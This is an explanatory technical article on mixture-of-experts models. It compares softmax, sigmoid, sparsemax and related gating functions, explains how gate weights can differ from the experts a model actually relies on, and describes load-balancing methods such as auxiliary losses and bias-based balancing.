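# Sigmoid and softmax gates in mixture-of-experts models: how they select experts and what their weights reveal

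## What a gate does in a mixture-of-experts model

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network in which some layers contain many sub-networks, called experts. Each of these layers also has a gate (many papers call it the router), a small learned network that gives each expert a weight for every input, setting how much that expert contributes. Many of the largest language models use this design because it lets a model store far more parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, than it has to use on any one input. How well the weights show which experts mattered depends partly on how the gate turns its scores into weights and partly on factors outside the gate.

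### The layer and its gate

The layer's input is a vector x, a list of numbers. In a language model x stands for one token, a word or a piece of a word, at some stage of its passage through the network. Every expert $E_i$ that runs takes x and computes an output vector. The gate takes x too and computes one number per expert, the gate weight $g_i(x)$. The layer multiplies each expert's output by its gate weight and adds up the results:

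$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

The gate first gives every expert a logit, a raw score that can be any real number. In the common form that *Router Sensitivity Under Lightweight Fine-Tuning Identifies Prunable Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) describes, the gate stores one vector $w_i$ per expert, and the logit is that vector's inner product with the input $x$, written $\langle w_i, x\rangle$ (the sum of the products of their matching entries). For inputs of a given magnitude, an expert's logit is higher when the input's direction is closer to that of its vector. An activation function, usually softmax or sigmoid, then converts the logits into weights. Softmax makes the weights sum to 1 across the experts, while sigmoid computes each expert's weight from its own logit alone.

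*On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2025) defines two ways to run such a layer. Dense routing runs all n experts on every input and gives each some weight. Sparse routing, or top-k routing, runs only the k experts with the highest selection scores. The selection score is the number used to rank the experts, which in the simplest gates is the logit. The remaining experts get a weight of zero, so the computer can skip them. The parameter count then grows with n, while the work per token grows roughly with k.

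### From four vowels to 896 experts

In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991), Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues trained small mixtures of experts to tell four vowels apart. The data came from 75 speakers, and each example consisted of two resonant frequencies of the voice. Each expert could only separate classes with a straight line. Mixtures of four experts needed 1,124 passes through the training data on average, compared with 2,209 for an ordinary network of about the same size, and both classified 90% of the test cases correctly.

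In Jacobs and colleagues' experiment, the gate was a softmax gate and every expert ran on every input. But all except two or three experts ended each run with weights of effectively zero on every case, partly because the training loss favoured using one expert per case. Of the remaining experts, one separated one pair of similar vowels and the others separated the second pair. This gate was unusually easy to read because there were few experts, most had effectively no weight, and the work of the rest could be plotted in two dimensions.

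With dense routing, every added expert adds computation, so a bigger model is also a slower one, as Li (2026) points out in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*. This did not matter for the vowel task. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, used a sparse layer inside a language model to add experts without adding computation. In one set of experiments they varied the number of experts from 4 to 4,096, ran four of them per input, and held the computation at about eight million multiply-and-add operations per step. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was 24% lower for the 4,096-expert model than for baseline models with the same computation. Sparse selection can make the gate's output jump, since a tiny change in x can replace one expert in the top k with another. Shazeer and colleagues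 found this worrying in theory but had seen no harm from it in practice.

However, the gate tended to settle into giving large weights to the same few experts every time. Those experts got more training and improved, so the gate selected them even more. Load balancing is the general name for methods that prevent this. It also makes better use of hardware, because engineers spread the experts over many processors, and the other processors have to wait for one that holds a popular expert.

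In 2017, Shazeer and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss that grew as the experts' total gate weights drifted apart. They had to add a second penalty because experts with equal totals could still receive very different numbers of inputs. One expert could receive a few inputs with large weights, and another many inputs with small ones, so the number of times an expert ran had to be tracked separately from the weight it received.

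The layer was later used in the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, where it replaces the feed-forward block that processes each token separately. Mixtral 8×7B, an open model that Li lists under 2024, has eight large experts per layer and runs two for each token. DeepSeekMoE, a design from the Chinese company DeepSeek, split the experts into smaller pieces and used more of them, which gives the gate more combinations to choose from. It also has shared experts, which run on every token without being chosen by the gate. They are meant to hold knowledge that every token needs, so that the other experts do not each have to learn it. *Grouped Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) traces the use of smaller, more numerous experts through later DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and GLM models. Shared experts are optional, and Qwen3-235B-A22B has none.

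A current example is Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for any one token, according to the *Kimi K3* model card. In each mixture-of-experts layer, the gate chooses 16 of 896 experts (under 2%), which run along with two shared experts. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, is a further-trained version of the same model, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*.

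### One token, one layer

*GC-MoE K3* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents faster processor code for this layer and specifies exactly what the layer computes. Suppose the token is "bank" in a sentence about a river. The layer receives it as a vector of 7,168 numbers that already carries some information about the surrounding words. The gate computes 896 logits from that vector, and a sigmoid turns each logit into a number between zero and one.

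The layer then adds a correction bias to each expert's sigmoid value. Each expert has its own bias, which the load-balancing method adjusts during training. The 16 experts with the highest totals run. To get their gate weights, the layer divides each of their sigmoid values, without the bias, by the sum of all 16.

The selection score and the gate weight are therefore different numbers. For example, an expert with a sigmoid value of 0.50 and a bias of 0.10 has a selection score of 0.60. It would be chosen for the last place over an expert with a sigmoid value of 0.55 and no bias, even though its own sigmoid value is lower. Its weight in the sum would still be based on 0.50.

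The 16 experts work on a compressed copy of the token's vector, 3,584 numbers long. The layer multiplies each expert's output by its gate weight, adds the products, rescales the sum to a standard size and expands it back to 7,168 numbers. The two shared experts process the full vector, and the layer adds their output at the end without a gate weight. "Bank" then moves to the next layer, which has its own gate and its own 896 experts.

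The gate of one layer has about 6.4 million parameters and the 896 experts together have about 29.6 billion, calculated from the dimensions that Li and colleagues give. Because the gate is so much smaller, it is much easier to inspect than the experts it selects. This is a good part of its appeal to anyone who wants to understand the model.

### Selection, weight and reliance

Three things about an expert are easy to confuse: whether it ran on a given input (selection), how large a gate weight it got (weight), and how much the model's output would change without it (reliance). The gate's outputs show selection and weight directly, but not reliance, which is usually what an auditor wants to know. Someone trying to find out which experts produced a harmful answer, or which ones a company could delete to make a model cheaper to run, needs to know what would happen if an expert were removed.

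*Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports an experiment that separates the effect of a gate's choice of experts from the effect of its weights. The model normally runs eight experts per token, and every variant kept that number. Keeping the gate's choices but discarding its weights raised perplexity on a standard text collection by 49.7%. Sampling the eight experts in proportion to the gate's probabilities, instead of taking the top eight, raised it by 310%, and choosing them uniformly at random raised it by 1,667%. In this model, choosing the right experts mattered much more than weighting them precisely. However, the model was trained with these weights, so the 49.7% measures the damage from removing them suddenly, and a model trained from the start with equal weights might do better. The experiment also doesn't show which of the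 eight chosen experts mattered most.

The direct way to test whether a model relies on an expert is to switch the expert off, which researchers call ablating it. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) replaces one expert's output with zero at one token and checks whether the model's prediction at that token changes. It also measures how much the layer's output changes. The layer's output can change without changing the prediction, because later layers may be unaffected by the change or compensate for it.

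A small made-up case shows how weight and reliance can part company even within one layer. Three experts run, and to keep things simple each returns a single number:

| Expert | Gate weight | Expert's output | Contribution | Layer output if its contribution becomes zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.3 | −2 | −0.6 | 1.6 |
| C | 0.1 | 10 | 1.0 | 0 |

The layer's output is 1.0. Expert C has the smallest weight but the largest effect, because its output is ten times A's. A has twice B's weight, yet removing either one changes the result by 0.6. The measured effect also depends on how an expert is removed. If the layer drops A and rescales the weights of B and C to sum to one, the output is still 1.0, so the expert with the most weight appears to have no effect. This happens because A's output equals the weighted average of B's and C's outputs.

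In Kimi K3, the shared experts contribute outside the weighted sum, so a gate weight of 0.5 means half of the weight among the 16 selected experts. It does not measure the expert's share of the whole output. The rescaling step also means that removing one expert changes the scale of the other fifteen. Other gates select a single expert and normalise its weight. Tran and colleagues note that a softmax over one selected expert always equals 1, whatever the logit, so the weight carries no information beyond the selection.

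An expert that did not run on an input contributed nothing to that layer's output for that input. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that blocking a single expert associated with time cut the probability under test by 33.7% on relevant prompts, and blocking one associated with places cut it by 23.2%. Blocking experts associated with counting words and with discourse had almost no effect, because those experts seldom reached the top k on the test prompts. Running does not show that an expert mattered, for the reasons in the table. With dense routing, every expert runs, so selection rules none of them out and only the weights distinguish them. If those weights are moderate and spread over many experts, there may be no obvious place to draw a line between the experts that matter and the rest.

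The distinction matters to both designers and analysts. A designer choosing a gate has to decide how many experts should run, how their weights should behave and how to keep them all in training. Designers usually make these choices for accuracy and speed, but the choices also determine what anyone can later learn from the weights. An analyst has to work with whatever gate the finished model has. Gate weights appeal to analysts mostly because the model already computes them. Kimi K3 has 92 mixture-of-experts layers and selects 16 experts in each, or 1,472 for a single token. Testing the model's reliance on each one separately would take 1,472 more runs for that token and would still miss experts that matter only in combination.

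## Turning scores into weights: softmax, sigmoid and their variants

A gate learns to produce logits during training, but the formula that turns them into weights is a design choice fixed before training starts. Different formulas can give very different weights for the same logits. To compare the formulas, suppose a layer has four experts, all of which run on every token, and the gate gives them the logits 3, 1, 0 and −1 for one token.

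### Softmax

Softmax raises $e$ (about 2.718) to the power of each logit $z_i$ and divides by the total:

$$g_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The four exponentials are 20.09, 2.72, 1 and 0.37. They add up to 24.17, so the weights are 0.83, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.02. The ratio of two weights depends only on the gap between their logits. A gap of one point makes the larger weight 2.7 times the smaller, and a gap of four points makes it 55 times the smaller. No weight is zero, however low its logit.

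To find out how the weights respond when one logit changes, take the logarithm of the formula, $\log g_i = z_i-\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$. A small rise in $z_j$ raises the first term only if $j$ and $i$ are the same expert, and it raises the sum's logarithm at the rate $g_j$. Multiplying through by $g_i$ gives

$$\frac{\partial g_i}{\partial z_i}=g_i(1-g_i),\qquad \frac{\partial g_i}{\partial z_j}=-g_i\,g_j\quad (j\neq i).$$

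Raising one expert's logit lowers every other expert's weight, because the derivative of a weight with respect to another expert's logit is always negative. As expert 2's logit rises from 1, its own weight initially grows at a rate of 0.100 per unit of logit, while expert 1's weight falls at a rate of 0.093, expert 3's at 0.005 and expert 4's at 0.002. The gain and the losses cancel because the weights sum to 1. Expert 1 loses the most because it had the largest weight, and the ratios among the weights of experts 1, 3 and 4 don't change.

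Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Sigmoid Self-Attention is Better than Softmax Self-Attention*, describe this as competition and suspect that it narrows a model's focus. Pham, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multinomial Logistic Mixture of Experts with Sigmoid Gating Function*, report the criticism that it lets a few experts dominate. The derivative alone is not enough to tell whether either claim is correct.

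### Sigmoid, with and without normalisation

A sigmoid gate computes each weight from that expert's own logit:

$$\sigma(z_i)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_i}}$$

The example's weights are now 0.95, 0.73, 0.50 and 0.27. They add up to 2.45, and in general the total can be anywhere between zero and the number of experts. The derivative of an expert's weight with respect to its own logit is $\sigma(z_i)(1-\sigma(z_i))$, and with respect to any other logit it is zero. Raising expert 2's logit therefore increases its weight at a rate of 0.197 per point and does not change the other three. The experts are still not fully independent, because the gate computes all four logits from the same token and training adjusts all the experts to reduce one shared loss.

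Softmax and sigmoid are closer relatives than the two formulas suggest. With only two experts, the softmax weight of the first is the sigmoid of the difference between the logits, $\sigma(z_1-z_2)$, as Martins and Astudillo (2016) note in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*. With more experts, a little algebra gives

$$g_i=\sigma\Big(z_i-\log\sum_{k\neq i}e^{z_k}\Big).$$

An expert's softmax weight is therefore also a sigmoid of its logit, but the other experts' logits set the threshold at which the weight equals one half. For expert 2 the threshold is 3.07, far above its logit of 1, so its weight is 0.11. A plain sigmoid has its threshold at zero for every expert, so the same logit gives a weight of 0.73.

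The sum of a plain sigmoid gate's weights grows with the number of experts. If 896 experts all had a logit of zero, their weights would sum to 448. *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention* (2024) addresses the same problem in attention, the mechanism by which a Transformer combines information from different tokens. It adds a constant of about $-\log n$ to all $n$ scores before applying the sigmoid. Each of the 896 experts would then get a weight of 1/897, almost the same as softmax's 1/896.

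Another remedy is to divide each sigmoid value by the sum:

$$g_i=\frac{\sigma(z_i)}{\sum_k\sigma(z_k)}$$

This is the normalised sigmoid gate. It gives the four example experts weights of 0.39, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.11. Kimi K3 uses it over its 16 selected experts. *On DeepSeekMoE* (Nguyen, Doan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V2 had a softmax gate and DeepSeek-V3 a normalised sigmoid gate. DeepSeek-V4 replaces the sigmoid with the square root of softplus, $\sqrt{\log(1+e^{z})}$.

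Dividing by the sum brings competition back. Differentiating $\log g_i=\log\sigma(z_i)-\log\sum_k\sigma(z_k)$ in the same way as before gives, for two different experts,

$$\frac{\partial g_i}{\partial z_j}=-(1-\sigma(z_j))\,g_i\,g_j,$$

and for an expert's own logit $(1-\sigma(z_i))\,g_i(1-g_i)$. These are the softmax derivatives multiplied by one extra factor, which is close to 1 when the changing logit is very negative and close to 0 when it is very positive. For expert 2 the factor is 0.27. Raising its logit increases its weight at a rate of 0.056, and experts 1, 3 and 4 lose weight at rates of 0.031, 0.016 and 0.009. So a claim that sigmoid gates avoid competition holds for the unnormalised gate. In a gate like Kimi K3's it holds only for the sigmoid values before the division.

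The normalised sigmoid is also a softmax on the altered logits $\log\sigma(z)$, since $\sigma(z) = e^{\log\sigma(z)}$. In the example, the altered logits are −0.05, −0.31, −0.69 and −1.31. The gap between experts 1 and 2 shrinks from 2 to 0.26, while the gap between experts 3 and 4 shrinks only from 1 to 0.62. The sigmoid's weights are much more even here because it shrinks gaps between high logits much more than gaps between low ones.

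### Measuring the spread

Routing entropy puts a number on how evenly a gate spreads its weights for one token:

$$H=-\sum_i g_i\log g_i,\qquad N_{\text{eff}}=e^{H}$$

The logarithm is natural, and an expert with zero weight adds nothing to $H$. $H$ is zero when one expert has all the weight and reaches its maximum, $\log n$, when all $n$ weights are equal. The effective number of experts, $N_{\text{eff}}$, is the number of equally weighted experts that would have the same entropy. The softmax weights in the example have an entropy of 0.60, or 1.8 effective experts. The normalised sigmoid weights have an entropy of 1.29, or 3.65 effective experts out of a possible 4.

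Both measures need weights that sum to 1, and the plain sigmoid weights sum to 2.45. An analyst can divide them by this total first and will get 3.65 again, but the result will not reflect the size of the total.

Published figures also depend on how researchers average over tokens. Suppose one token has one effective expert and another has four. Averaging these numbers gives 2.5, but averaging the two entropies and then taking the exponential gives 2. *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) averages the effective numbers themselves to measure how many experts a typical input engages. In its experiments, conditioning one type of input on another raised that average from 1.88 to 3.25 without a significant change in accuracy.

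*Do Mixture-of-Experts Routers Benefit from Ensembling?* (2026) distinguishes local usage, which it computes for each input and then averages, from global usage, which it computes once from the average weights over a whole data set. A gate that sends each of four tokens entirely to a different expert has the lowest possible local usage and the highest possible global usage. Saying that a gate "uses all its experts" could therefore refer to either. Load balancing mainly concerns global usage, while reading the weights for a particular token concerns local usage.

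The weights also depend on which experts the gate normalises over. If only the top two of the four example experts run and the gate normalises over those two, softmax gives 0.88 and 0.12 (1.4 effective experts) and the normalised sigmoid gives 0.57 and 0.43 (almost 2). In a sparse layer, the effective number computed after selection cannot exceed k, however evenly the gate scored the experts it left out.

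### Changing the level and the scale of the logits

The example seems to show that softmax concentrates and sigmoid spreads. But this depends on where the logits are. Adding the same constant $c$ to every logit multiplies every exponential in softmax by $e^c$, and the constant cancels in the division. Softmax therefore depends only on differences between logits. The constant can even be different for every token, as Rastegar (2026) points out in *Soft-to-Hard Routing in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Models*. Sigmoid gates do not have this property:

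| Logits | Softmax weights | Plain sigmoid weights | Sigmoid total | Normalised sigmoid weights | Effective experts, normalised sigmoid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7, 5, 4, 3 | 0.83, 0.11, 0.04, 0.02 | 1.00, 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 | 3.93 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.24 | 4.00 |
| 3, 1, 0, −1 | 0.83, 0.11, 0.04, 0.02 | 0.95, 0.73, 0.50, 0.27 | 2.45 | 0.39, 0.30, 0.20, 0.11 | 3.65 |
| −1, −3, −4, −5 | 0.83, 0.11, 0.04, 0.02 | 0.27, 0.05, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.79, 0.14, 0.05, 0.02 | 2.00 |

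Adding 4 to every logit makes the normalised sigmoid almost uniform, while subtracting 4 brings it close to softmax. These effects follow from the sigmoid's formula, $e^{z}/(1+e^{z})$. When a logit is very negative, the denominator is almost 1, so the sigmoid behaves like the exponential in softmax. When a logit is very positive, the numerator and denominator are nearly equal, so the sigmoid is close to 1 and further increases hardly change it.

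So for a single token, either gate can produce any set of positive weights that sum to 1. A softmax gate gives 0.39, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.11 if its logits are the altered ones above. A normalised sigmoid gate can get arbitrarily close to the softmax weights if its logits are low enough. The two gates need different logits to produce the same weights, so they differ in how easily training reaches those weights.

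Temperature is the usual control over the scale of the logits. A softmax gate with temperature $T$ divides every logit by $T$ before exponentiating:

$$g_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

At a temperature of 4, the example's softmax weights are 0.41, 0.25, 0.19 and 0.15, with 3.7 effective experts. This is close to the normalised sigmoid's first result, but no temperature matches it exactly. At any temperature, the ratio of expert 1's softmax weight to expert 2's is larger than the ratio of expert 3's to expert 4's, because expert 1 leads by two points and expert 3 by only one. In the normalised sigmoid gate, the second ratio is larger (1.9 against 1.3).

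Lowering the temperature to 0.5 gives expert 1 a weight of 0.98. *Grassmannian Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) gives the derivative of the entropy with respect to the scale of the logits. The derivative is never positive, and entropy falls as the scale increases unless all the logits are equal.

A softmax gate is nearly all-or-nothing when the gap $\Delta$ between the two highest logits is large relative to the temperature $T$. Rastegar shows that, for $n$ experts, the combined weight of all but the top one is at most $(n-1)e^{-\Delta/T}$. In an example with a gap of 2 and a temperature of 0.5, this limit is 0.055 and the actual combined weight is 0.021. At any temperature, two experts can nearly tie on some tokens and share the weight almost equally.

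As the temperature of a normalised sigmoid gate falls to zero, by contrast, all experts with positive logits approach the same weight, because their sigmoid values go to 1. If any logit is positive, the weights of experts with negative logits go to 0. The example's weights approach 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. The top expert gets all the weight only when all the other logits are negative. Pham and colleagues analyse a version of this gate with an extra learned multiplier for each expert, which is left out here.

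A temperature set before training doesn't determine the spread either. Training can cancel a temperature of 4 by making the gate's stored expert vectors four times as long, which multiplies every logit by 4.

Trained gates vary widely in how evenly they spread probability across experts. In the regression experiments of *Sparsity Saves Compute, Not Samples* (2026), gates over four experts had average entropies of at most 0.166, or about 1.2 effective experts. *Evaluating Expert Contributions in a MoE LLM for Quiz-Based Tasks* (2025) measured a language model whose gates distribute probability over 64 experts and found average entropies between 3.47 and 3.89 depending on the layer, or roughly 32 to 49 effective experts. The models, tasks and numbers of experts differ too much to isolate a cause.

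*How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (Brogueira, Treviso and Couceiro, 2026) gives a more direct example of a softmax gate that spreads its weight widely. In the paper's language model, which has about a billion parameters, each token went through the top two of 27 experts. On average, the softmax assigned 66% of its weight to the 25 experts that did not run. The layer then rescaled the two remaining weights to sum to 1, so the weights it used don't show how much the other experts had received.

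### Gates that give exact zeros

Softmax and sigmoid always leave every expert with some weight, so a sparse layer has to cut experts off by a separate top-k rule. Other functions can set weights to zero by themselves. Sparsemax, which Martins and Astudillo introduced, subtracts a threshold $\tau$ from every logit and replaces negative results with zero:

$$g_i=\max(0,\;z_i-\tau)$$

The threshold is the value that makes the weights sum to 1. It can be found by sorting the logits from highest to lowest and adding experts until the next one would fall below the threshold. Keeping only expert 1 requires $\tau=2$. Expert 2's logit is 1, which is below that threshold, so the weights are 1, 0, 0 and 0. If all the logits are divided by 4, the threshold is 0 and the weights are 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0. As with softmax, adding the same constant to every logit leaves sparsemax's weights unchanged, but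 sparsemax can give more than one expert a nonzero weight.

If $m$ experts have positive weight, raising one's logit increases its weight at a rate of $1-1/m$ and lowers each of the other $m-1$ positive weights at a rate of $1/m$. Experts with zero weight have no influence until their logits reach the threshold. When one expert has all the weight, all the derivatives are zero, so that token gives the gate no training signal through its weights.

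Entmax is a family of functions that connects softmax and sparsemax. A parameter $\alpha$ sets the position: softmax is the limit as $\alpha$ approaches 1, and sparsemax is the case $\alpha=2$. The general form is

$$g_i=\max\big(0,\;(\alpha-1)z_i-\tau\big)^{1/(\alpha-1)}.$$

As *Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (2019) explains, sparsemax weights follow straight lines as a logit changes, while for other values of $\alpha$ the exponent turns those lines into curves. Brogueira and colleagues prove that one expert gets all the weight exactly when the gap between the two highest logits is at least $1/(\alpha-1)$, which is 1 for sparsemax and 2 for 1.5-entmax. The gap in the example is 2, so 1.5-entmax also gives 1, 0, 0 and 0. With two experts and a gap of 0.5, the second expert gets 0.25 under sparsemax, 0.33 under 1.5-entmax and 0.38 under softmax.

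Brogueira and colleagues then tested whether functions that can produce zeros do so after training. They trained language models of about 300 million and one billion parameters that were identical except for this function. The larger models gave these results:

| Function | Gap at which one expert takes all | Typical spread of the logits | Tokens sent to one expert instead of two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
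| Softmax | none | 0.86 | 0% |
| 1.5-entmax | 2 | 0.32–0.38 | 0.05% |
| Sparsemax | 1 | 0.32–0.38 | 6.9% |
| Normmax | 1 | 0.32–0.38 | 21.3% |

Normmax, another sparse function, tends to give more even weights to the experts it keeps. The spread of a token's logits is their root mean square distance from their average, which is 1.48 in the four-logit example.

The 1.5-entmax gate almost never dropped an expert because the logits it learned were too close together. In the softmax model, 7.8% of the gaps between logits were 2 or more. Sparsemax and normmax have the same threshold for giving one expert all the weight, yet normmax did so three times as often, so the difference must come from the logits that the two gates learned. Each result comes from a single training run, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference between 0.05% and 21.3% is large.

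None of the sparse functions predicted text better than softmax, but they made the trained models less sensitive to the number of experts run per token. When the researchers ran eight experts per token in models trained with two, the softmax model's loss rose by 0.58 and the sparsemax model's by only 0.02, since sparsemax gave most of the extra experts a weight of zero.

A ReLU gate keeps positive logits as they are and sets negative ones to zero, $g_i=\max(0,z_i)$, which gives 3, 1, 0 and 0 in the example. The weights need not sum to 1, and, as with a plain sigmoid, one expert's logit has no effect on another's weight. *ReMoE* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2024) uses this gate instead of top-k selection, so the number of active experts can vary from token to token. A penalty on the total weight keeps the average number of active experts near a target. Training strengthens the penalty by 20% whenever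 too many experts are active and weakens it when too few are.

One benefit is that an expert's weight is already near zero when the expert switches on or off. Wang and colleagues compare this with a top-1 softmax gate whose softmax outputs move from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51). The first expert's weight drops from 0.51 to 0 and the second's jumps from 0 to 0.51, although the logits have barely changed.

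### What each gate discards

Softmax weights reveal the differences between logits, since $\log(g_i/g_j)=z_i-z_j$, but not their common level. For example, the logits 7, 5, 4, 3 and −1, −3, −4, −5 give identical weights. An analyst with access to the gate can look at the logits directly, but in a softmax gate their level has no effect on the layer's output, so training on the prediction loss does nothing to make it meaningful. Nguyen and colleagues have to fix one expert's gate parameters at zero in their softmax analysis because otherwise many different parameter settings would describe the same gate.

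A plain sigmoid gate preserves information about the overall level of the logits. Its total weight in the example is 3.93 at the highest level and 0.34 at the lowest, so a low total can mean that no expert fits the token well. In a Transformer, the layer's output is added to its input vector, so a small total leaves the token nearly unchanged. A softmax gate's weights always sum to 1, even if every expert is a poor match. A ReLU gate can give every expert zero weight, and would switch off all four experts with the logits −1, −3, −4 and −5.

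However, the total is evidence of fit only if the experts' outputs are similar in size, because training can compensate for smaller weights with larger outputs.

The normalised sigmoid gate divides each sigmoid value by their total, so the weights no longer show that total, but the overall level of the logits still affects how even the weights are. Even weights can mean that the logits are nearly equal or that all of them are high. In the top row of the first table, expert 1's logit is four points above expert 4's, yet their weights are 0.25 and 0.24. Softmax would make expert 1's weight 55 times as large as expert 4's. The sigmoid values before normalisation help to distinguish the two cases, and in a model like Kimi K3 the gate already computes them.

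Raw weights are therefore not comparable across gates, and neither are results based on a fixed cut-off. For example, if every expert with a weight above 0.1 counts as important, the logits 3, 1, 0 and −1 give two important experts under softmax, four under the normalised sigmoid and one under sparsemax.

The number of selected experts also affects how large a normalised sigmoid weight can be. If 16 selected experts all have logits of zero or more, their sigmoid values lie between 0.5 and 1. After normalisation, the largest possible weight is 1/(1 + 15 × 0.5), or 0.118. No expert on such a token would be classed as important under a cut-off of 0.2, while softmax could give one expert nearly all the weight from the same logits.

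For a given token, all these functions rank the experts in the same order, apart from ties at zero, so expert 1 comes first under all of them. Comparing one expert's weight across tokens is less reliable, even within a single gate, because its softmax weight also depends on the other experts' logits. If expert 1's logit fell from 3 to −1 on the next token and the other logits stayed the same, expert 2's softmax weight would rise from 0.11 to 0.61, while its plain sigmoid weight would stay at 0.73.

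## Choosing which experts run and keeping them all in use

In a sparse layer, the activation function determines the weights of the chosen experts but has little direct effect on which experts the gate chooses. It has more effect on that choice once load balancing adjusts the scores.

### The same logits give the same experts

The exponential and the sigmoid are both strictly increasing, so an expert with a higher logit always gets a higher score. Softmax and the normalised sigmoid then divide all of a token's scores by the same positive total, which leaves their order unchanged. The k highest scores therefore belong to the experts with the k highest logits. With the logits 3, 1, 0 and −1, a top-2 layer runs experts 1 and 2 under any of these gates.

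Replacing softmax with sigmoid in a trained model would still send each token to the same experts in the first mixture-of-experts layer, but it would change the weights assigned to those experts and therefore the layer's output. Later layers would then receive different inputs and might select different experts. The activation also affects the gradients, which determine how training adjusts each parameter, so two models that differ only in their activation will learn different logits and may select different experts.

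The argument also holds only if k is fixed. In *DECO*, Song, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe an alternative, top-p selection, in which the layer adds experts in order of score until their combined weight reaches a threshold p. If p is 0.8, the layer runs one expert under softmax, which gives expert 1 a weight of 0.83. It runs three under the normalised sigmoid, which gives weights of 0.39, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.11.

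### Rescaling the chosen weights

Many softmax layers compute weights for all n experts, keep the top k and divide those by their sum. This gives exactly the same result as applying softmax to the k chosen logits alone. Let $S$ be the set of chosen experts and $Z$ the sum of all n exponentials. For any expert $i$ in $S$,

$$\frac{e^{z_i}/Z}{\sum_{j\in S}e^{z_j}/Z}=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j\in S}e^{z_j}}.$$

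$Z$ cancels, and every logit outside $S$ disappears with it. In the example, both routes give the top two experts 0.88 and 0.12.

The logits of unselected experts can affect which experts run, but because of the cancellation, they have no effect on the rescaled weights for a given set of chosen experts. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, mistakenly state that these logits influence even the rescaled weights in a Qwen3 model.

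An expert outside the top k therefore learns nothing from the prediction loss on that token, because its parameters were not used and a small change in its logit would not have changed the output. If a softmax layer skips the rescaling, however, the rejected logits stay in $Z$ and the prediction loss can still adjust them.

With k = 1, the rescaled weight is 1 whatever the activation, so its derivative with respect to the logit is zero. The choice of expert provides no gradient either, since a tiny change in a logit almost never changes which expert is chosen. The prediction loss therefore can't train such a gate. A top-1 layer avoids this by using the score before rescaling. In the example, expert 1 would then have a softmax weight of 0.83, which changes at a rate of 0.14 per unit of logit, or a plain sigmoid weight of 0.95, which changes at a rate of 0.045.

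### A penalty for uneven use

The usual form of load balancing is an auxiliary loss, a penalty on top of the prediction loss like those that Shazeer and colleagues used in 2017. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, a different team from the one behind ReMoE, give the common form for a sequence of $T$ tokens:

$$L_{\text{bal}}=\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{n}f_iP_i,\qquad f_i=\frac{n}{kT}\,c_i,\qquad P_i=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}s_{i,t}$$

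Here $c_i$ is the number of tokens routed to expert $i$, and $s_{i,t}$ is the expert's score for token $t$ after the activation. An expert with an even share of tokens has $f_i = 1$. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose 100 tokens each select two of four experts, and the experts receive 80, 60, 40 and 20 tokens. The values of $f_i$ are then 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4. If the average softmax weights $P_i$ are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the sum $\sum_i f_i P_i$ is 1.20, compared with 1 under perfect balance. The counts provide no gradient, so training can reduce the penalty only through the average weights. The derivative with respect to $P_i$ is $\alpha f_i$, which pushes expert 1's average down four times as hard as expert 4's. Because softmax weights sum to 1, any weight that expert 1 loses goes to the other experts.

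Plain sigmoid scores have no fixed total, so training could shrink the penalty by lowering every score, without moving any tokens to other experts. DeepSeek-V3 uses a weak penalty of this kind and avoids this problem by dividing each token's sigmoid scores by their total over all experts before averaging them.

The penalty's main drawback is that its gradient can conflict with that of the prediction loss. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) describes this as a conflict between balancing and specialisation, because the expert that handles a kind of token best may already have too many tokens. Wang and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 0.01. Low values left the load very uneven, and high values made the model noticeably worse at predicting text.

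In a method called Expert Choice, each expert chooses a fixed number of tokens, which gives perfect balance without a penalty. But a language model must predict each token from the earlier ones only, and under Expert Choice a later token can take an earlier token's place with an expert. The choice of experts for the earlier token then reveals information about what comes next. For a model with nine mixture-of-experts layers, 16 experts per layer and an average of two experts per token, Wang and colleagues calculate that more than 50 bits per token could leak, enough to identify the next token. They also trained a model in which experts chose from blocks of 512 tokens instead of 8,192. Its loss fell by about 10%, an implausibly large drop, and shuffling tokens between blocks reduced the effect.

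### Balancing with a bias

Wang and colleagues proposed a method that balances the load without adding a gradient, and DeepSeek adopted it for DeepSeek-V3. Each of that model's mixture-of-experts layers has one shared expert and 256 others, eight of which run per token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the gate ranks the 256 experts by sigmoid score plus bias, then normalises the unbiased scores of the chosen eight to get their weights. Kimi K3's gate chooses and weights experts in the same way.

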